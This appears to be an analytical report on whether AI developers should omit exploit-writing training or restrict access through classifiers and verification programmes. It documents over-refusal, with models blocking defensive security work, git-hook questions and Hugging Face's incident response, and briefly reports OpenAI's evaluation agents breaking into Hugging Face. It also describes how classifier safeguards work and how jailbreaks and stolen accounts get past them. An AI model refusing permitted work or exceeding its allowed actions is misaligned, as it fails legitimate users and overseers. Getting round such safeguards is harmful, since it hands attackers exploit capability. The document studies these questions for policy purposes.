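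Defenders can use that time to remove old flaws. About four months before GLM 5.3 came out, Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* agrees with Chauvin that making flaws easier to find eventually favours defenders. But GLM 5.3 broke into Firefox versions released months after those repairs, partly by using N-days that later fixes had revealed. To keep benefiting after the delay ends, software makers also have to shorten the patch gap or prevent whole classes of flaw, for instance by moving important code to languages that rule out most memory errors.

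Delaying attackers helps less where updates take longer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that companies often have to test patches first and shut systems down to install them. Some equipment never gets the fix. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said most of the French supermarket systems that failed in an October cyberattack were older models that no longer received patches. A delay helps the owners of such equipment only if they use the time to replace or isolate it.

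The formula for usable attacks can give a rough idea of how much the length of the lag matters. With its invented numbers, leaving out exploit training gave 32.5 usable attacks while attackers lacked the skill and 162.5 once they got it elsewhere. Including training that attackers could also use gave 110. Over a year, if open-weight models catch up after four months, leaving out the training gives an average of about 119 usable attacks, slightly worse than 110. If they take seven months, the average is about 87, which is clearly better. The break-even lag is just under five months, inside AISI's range. A shorter comparison period would favour leaving out the training, and a developer who stays ahead can renew the delay with each new model.

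OpenAI says its model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote 948 working exploits that gave the attacker higher privileges (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, attackers could have a similar model between March and June 2027.

### What attackers have done so far

Observed attacks have been simpler than the Firefox trial. In November 2026, Google's threat analysts reported the first case they had seen of attackers using automation to find and exploit flaws without a human in the loop. They had found an exposed server running a tool called exploit_agent, connected to several frontier and local models. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the tool compared the code of popular web applications before and after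 patches, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

This is direct evidence that attackers use AI to exploit N-days, but we can learn little from it about advanced exploit skill, since a good general programming model may be able to exploit simple web flaws. The operator could also switch between models, so leaving exploit training out of one would have been only a minor obstacle.

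Google also described attacks in August on PaperCut, which offices use to manage printers. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that the attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, then went after hundreds of organisations. They began about four days after the flaws became public. The Korean news site Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in another program, Marimo, within ten hours of its disclosure. That speed alone does not show that AI wrote the exploit.

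Other attackers have used ready-made kits. ARTEX is a free penetration-testing tool that relies on whichever AI model the user connects to it. The FBI warned in November that attackers had used it against banks, governments and other organisations, and that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers most often chose low-cost Chinese models, partly because these had no visible guardrails when the attacker described the work as security testing. This supports the claim that attackers go elsewhere when one developer's model is unhelpful.

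Google says these intrusions still work the same way, with attackers relying on compromised credentials and unpatched systems. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an earlier case in which attackers used agents to plan, build and run a campaign to harvest login details in less than six hours. Opus 5's results on AISI's ranges suggested that leaving out exploit training would do little to prevent this kind of attack.

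Attackers also show little sign yet of exploiting a larger share of published flaws. Google found that disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. If they grew at about the same rate, the share of flaws that attackers used barely changed. The counts end in August, when GLM 5.3 came out, and exclude attacks that nobody noticed. Many exploits written with AI also fail. After PHP, a programming language used for websites, received fixes for two flaws in October, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work.

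### Delay for attackers or a handicap for defenders

Leaving out exploit training has an advantage over safeguards when criminals steal access to a model. Google's analysts described a market that resells such access, and in the worst cases thieves ran up $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. A thief or someone who gets past the safeguards can use whatever skill the model has. But a model may have plenty of exploit skill without the training. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 completed about twice as many exploits as GLM 5.3, though Anthropic says Opus 5 had no deliberate security training. Leaving out the training therefore did not keep Opus 5's exploit skill below that of a model attackers could download a month later.

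Leaving exploit skill out of a model seems more likely to handicap defenders when they have to decide which patches are urgent. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws that Xiao and colleagues tested. Mythos Preview could crash the machine with 13 of these and gained full control with one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. An attacker with such a model can learn within hours which patched flaws are worth exploiting, while a defender without one may rely on a rating based on what a human attacker could do. Microsoft could run these tests itself, though, and publish better ratings for all its customers.

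The security company Forescout found another imbalance when it tested models on two exploit tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both, while Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, completed both. An attacker can use Kimi, but a defender whose employer approves only certain models may not be able to. GPT-5.3-Codex refused because of a safeguard, but a defender limited to a model without exploit skill would be in the same position.

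Defenders can download open-weight models too. A reader commenting on Schneier's post says that the open-source developer quoted there already uses DeepSeek V4-Pro alongside Claude, and that small maintainers like him lack access to the strongest models. Once an open-weight model can write good exploits, defenders who are able and allowed to run it won't need a more cautious AI developer to provide that skill. One AI developer's restraint therefore has its largest effects in the months before open-weight models catch up, when attackers find it harder to turn new patches into exploits and defenders find it harder to tell which patches matter most.

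## Access limits as an alternative to leaving out the training

A developer can also train a model to write exploits but let only verified defenders use that skill, and have the model refuse such requests from everyone else. These restrictions have to hold every time somebody asks for an attack, whereas a model that never learned to write exploits couldn't provide one anyway.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Opus 5 became good at exploits without deliberate security training, so Anthropic had to restrict it too. Leaving out the training may still make such restrictions less critical.

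### What an unverified user can do with Opus 5

Anyone can use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but users must be verified to use it for searching compiled programs, penetration testing or writing exploits. When the model came out, verified professionals could use it to hunt for bug bounties and research vulnerabilities, and business customers could also apply to use it for penetration tests. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists ransomware and mass data theft among the uses that an ordinary application for verification does not unlock.

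Two classifiers enforce these rules. The first is a probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the second, a separate language model that considers the probe's result when deciding whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful cyber requests and on attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model acts on its own.

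A second check is useful because attacks are presumably rare among the requests a model receives. In an invented example, 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, and the probe flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of everything else. It flags 95 attacks but also 999 innocent requests. If the second model confirms 95% of the flagged attacks and clears 90% of the flagged innocent requests, the system blocks about 90 attacks and 100 innocent requests. Even fairly accurate checks can therefore block more innocent requests than attacks.

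Anthropic treats access to source code as a sign of defensive use because a program's owners have it, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Looking for bugs in source code is also a routine part of programming. The company concedes that some searches for bugs in compiled programs are innocent. For instance, a hospital checking the software in a device it has bought may not have the source code.

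The rule works less well for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. An attacker could have Opus 5 find a flaw in Firefox or the Linux kernel and then have the open-weight GLM 5.3 write the exploit. Blocking exploit requests in Opus 5 doesn't prevent this. Anthropic defends open access to vulnerability finding by arguing that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers do from the same reports.

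Outside testers had little success against Opus 5's safeguards, though a well-funded attacker could try for much longer than they did. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one test task, using prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed with 150 attempts per task.

### Fable 5 and the complaints about over-blocking

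Anthropic restricted Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, more tightly when it came out in June 2026. The company sorts security requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or evading detection.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as exploit development and penetration testing.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
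- **Benign use**, such as fixing known flaws and analysing logs.

The classifiers are meant to block the first two categories, but they also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. This limits what attackers gain, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The standard also changes as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021 that would give attackers nothing new if a model found it today, but would have helped them greatly if a model had revealed it before anyone knew of it.

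Researchers complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too strict as soon as the model was released. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic had acknowledged that the restrictions were stricter than ideal.

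Helton (2026) had made a similar complaint in April in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton described asking Anthropic's coding agent about new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes to code. The agent's safeguards blocked the question as a violation of the company's usage policy.

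These anecdotes don't show how often legitimate work gets blocked, but a block at the wrong moment can hinder urgent work. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to use leading models to respond, the models refused to help with critical defensive work, and the company switched to open-weight models.

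Anthropic reports that Opus 5 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 while catching nearly as many harmful requests. The company relaxed the rules to help customers write secure code, and it doesn't say that Opus 5's weaker exploit skill influenced the decision. Still, a classifier's mistake does less damage when the model is less capable. Leaving out exploit training could therefore help ordinary defenders, because a developer could use a narrower safety margin and block less of their work.

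### OpenAI's Daybreak and the 95% figure

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. In August 2026, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the external filters that screen security requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, including vulnerability discovery, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training, for exploit validation, advanced vulnerability research and security testing.

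OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard version of Sol and 2.0% for Sol under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI says the test measures how often a model will respond to requests for exploit chains, ways around login checks and similar work, and that it created the test to show the reduction in refusals. The Next Web also describes the figure as a refusal rate. An answer can therefore count as complete without containing a working exploit.

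Removing the external filters raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the remaining refusals came from the model itself. A customer with Daybreak Blue therefore still can't get help with most requests of this kind. OpenAI had to retrain the model to change that. An earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the requests.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding zero-days and building exploit chains. Its tests of skill gave mixed results:

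| Test | Which model did better |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym: turning known flaws into exploits | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding new flaws, showing their maximum impact and rating their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding flaws and writing useful reports | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with 300 turns | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The gap on ExploitBench narrowed with 600 turns. Sol's lead there shows that it can write exploits, so its 2% completion rate in the other test reflects its refusal of almost every advanced request rather than a lack of skill.

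This is one of the few comparisons between a model and a version of it with extra training in exploitation, so it is also evidence about whether such training helps defenders. The version with extra training did better on severity, which supports the argument that exploit skill improves triage. Its worse result on discovery and reporting counts against a general benefit, although OpenAI attributes that result to shorter, less detailed reports. Neither result isolates the effect of exploit training, because OpenAI also trained the model to find flaws and to refuse less. The task in the severity test was to write exploits with the greatest possible impact, so a model more willing to write them may have had an advantage.

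### Whether safeguards can tell defence from attack

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks, mostly based on real vulnerabilities. Each task has three phases, and the model starts each one afresh. In the analysis phase, it must find and explain a flaw in source code. In the proof-of-concept phase, it receives a description of the flaw and must demonstrate it. In the exploit phase, it must achieve an attacker's goal, such as running commands or retrieving private information.

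Three security experts scored every proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how much of an attacker's work it would do. A 1 means it only triggers the flaw, and a 4 means it already causes the harm or would need only trivial changes to do so. Saebo and colleagues count all 430 analyses as safe, along with the 157 proofs of concept that scored 1 or 2. They count the other 273 proofs of concept and all the exploits as risky.

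Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They differed only in how many analyses they helped with. GPT-6 Astra helped with 425 of the 430, while Opus 5.5's overall rate implies that it helped with about 221. The researchers counted a request to Opus 5.5 as refused if the system passed it to the older Opus 5, so some of those users might still have received an answer.

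Opus 5.5's refusals were also concentrated in open-ended requests. Its reported success rates imply that it helped with nearly all of the 190 analyses that the researchers could grade automatically, where the request named the files to search. It must therefore have refused more than four fifths of the other 240, which were more open-ended and mostly came with a running copy of the vulnerable software. The classifier may have flagged these requests as attacks because they included a live target. If so, the safeguards would rarely affect a programmer reviewing a file but would usually block a defender testing a whole service.

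The other two closed models did not separate safe from risky requests well either. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safer proofs of concept and 13% of the riskier ones. Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer ones (93%) than the riskier ones (76%). The three open-weight models hardly refused anything, and GLM 5.3 refused none of its 1,290 requests. On the risky requests that the researchers could grade, the open-weight models succeeded 59% to 64% of the time.

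GPT-6 Astra's results are almost what a developer would get by allowing all analysis and blocking everything else. Such a rule is crude but has some justification. Nearly two thirds of the proofs of concept counted as risky, partly because demonstrating a web flaw often means carrying out the attack. When the researchers gave two open-weight models proofs of concept with a score of 4, each model turned 26 of 27 into working exploits. Without the proofs of concept, the models had succeeded in 15 and 21 cases. The experts also found it hard to decide which proofs of concept were risky, and any two of them disagreed about 18% of the time.

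Stating a legitimate purpose did not reliably help. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 complied with 53% of safe requests when the user gave no reason, but with 37% when the user claimed to be doing a university assignment. The same claim cut GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests from 55% to 21%. A developer has good reason to ignore such claims, since attackers can make them too, but then needs another way to establish who the user is.

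Late refusals are another weakness. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before it refused. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra left working results, including six exploits, in 12 of the phases they refused. GPT-6 Astra nearly always refused immediately, which avoids this problem.

External filters caused 99.5% of the closed models' refusals in *CyberDualEval*. In OpenAI's own test, Sol refused almost everything even without such filters. Both findings can be true because a filter that stops a request first hides what the model would have done, and OpenAI may have chosen requests that Sol was especially likely to refuse. Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once and did not test Opus 5 or GPT-5.6-Cyber, so their results provide little evidence about the help that verified defenders receive.

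### Who passes verification

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules for newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1:

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
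| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher or the maintainer of a small open-source project can therefore get help confirming a flaw but not developing an exploit. They could still benefit from Mythos 5.1's better judgement of severity, but couldn't use the model to test a defence against a complete attack.

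Small companies can qualify for Red Team Access, but the requirements are easier for large ones to meet. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, membership of an established security body or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Every applicant also needs background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

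An organisation's application may fail for reasons unrelated to its competence. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where the applicant operates and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, but existing members of Project Glasswing move to that level without a new review for current models.

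Favouring large organisations excludes many people, but most of them can rely on tests by the makers of browsers and operating systems, which limits the harm to defenders. The harm is greater for widely used open-source libraries with one or two volunteer maintainers. Security firms can serve such projects once Anthropic approves the service, but customers cannot yet use a product that lets them prompt the verified model directly.

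Anthropic warns that even verified users may still encounter refusals for permitted work. It also requires most of them to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, which may be a problem for companies that handle confidential code.

### How much failure a developer can tolerate

One way restrictions can fail is that a user finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to SC Media, AISI needed only a few hours to develop one that made Fable 5 answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days AISI had extended it to tasks with several steps, though it did not complete a long attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found one jailbreak for an earlier OpenAI model that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

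An attacker could also take over a verified account. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, and Anthropic is phasing out long-lived access keys. These measures make stolen passwords less useful but don't stop an insider.

Theft of the model's weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model without any of the restrictions. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades", since the capability remains in the model. Leaving out exploit training has its clearest advantage in the case of theft.

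Limiting access to verified customers also doesn't control a developer's own systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. A model with less exploit skill would be less dangerous in such an accident.

The formula for usable attacks gives a rough idea of how reliable the restrictions need to be. With its invented numbers, and attackers who otherwise lack the skill, training the model and restricting access to it lowers usable attacks from 32.5 to 22, but they rise to 110 if the restrictions fail. This approach is therefore better than leaving out the training only if the probability of failure is below about 12%.

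That calculation assumes that every defender benefits from the training. If verified defenders do only a fifth of the fixing, the restricted model lowers usable attacks only to 30.4, and a failure raises them to 152. The table shows the highest probability of failure at which restricted training would still be worthwhile.

| Share of fixing done by verified defenders | Attackers cannot get the skill elsewhere | Even chance that they can |
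|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 72% |
| One fifth | 2% | 10% |

Narrow access makes a leak less likely but greatly reduces the benefit that would justify the risk. The calculation assumes that any failure gives attackers the full capability, but a jailbreak that takes days of work and succeeds on one task gives them much less than stolen weights do. A developer can also quickly block a jailbreak or suspend an account, but cannot recall copied weights.

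A developer can combine the two approaches by leaving exploit training out of its general model and adding it to a separate one for verified users. GPT-5.6-Cyber and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber are examples of separate models with specialised security training. Under this arrangement, someone who bypasses the general model's safeguards gains only the exploit skill that came with its general ability. Unverified defenders lose little, because the safeguards would have denied them help with exploits anyway. Their main loss would be in triage, if exploit training makes a model better at judging severity even when it only reads code.
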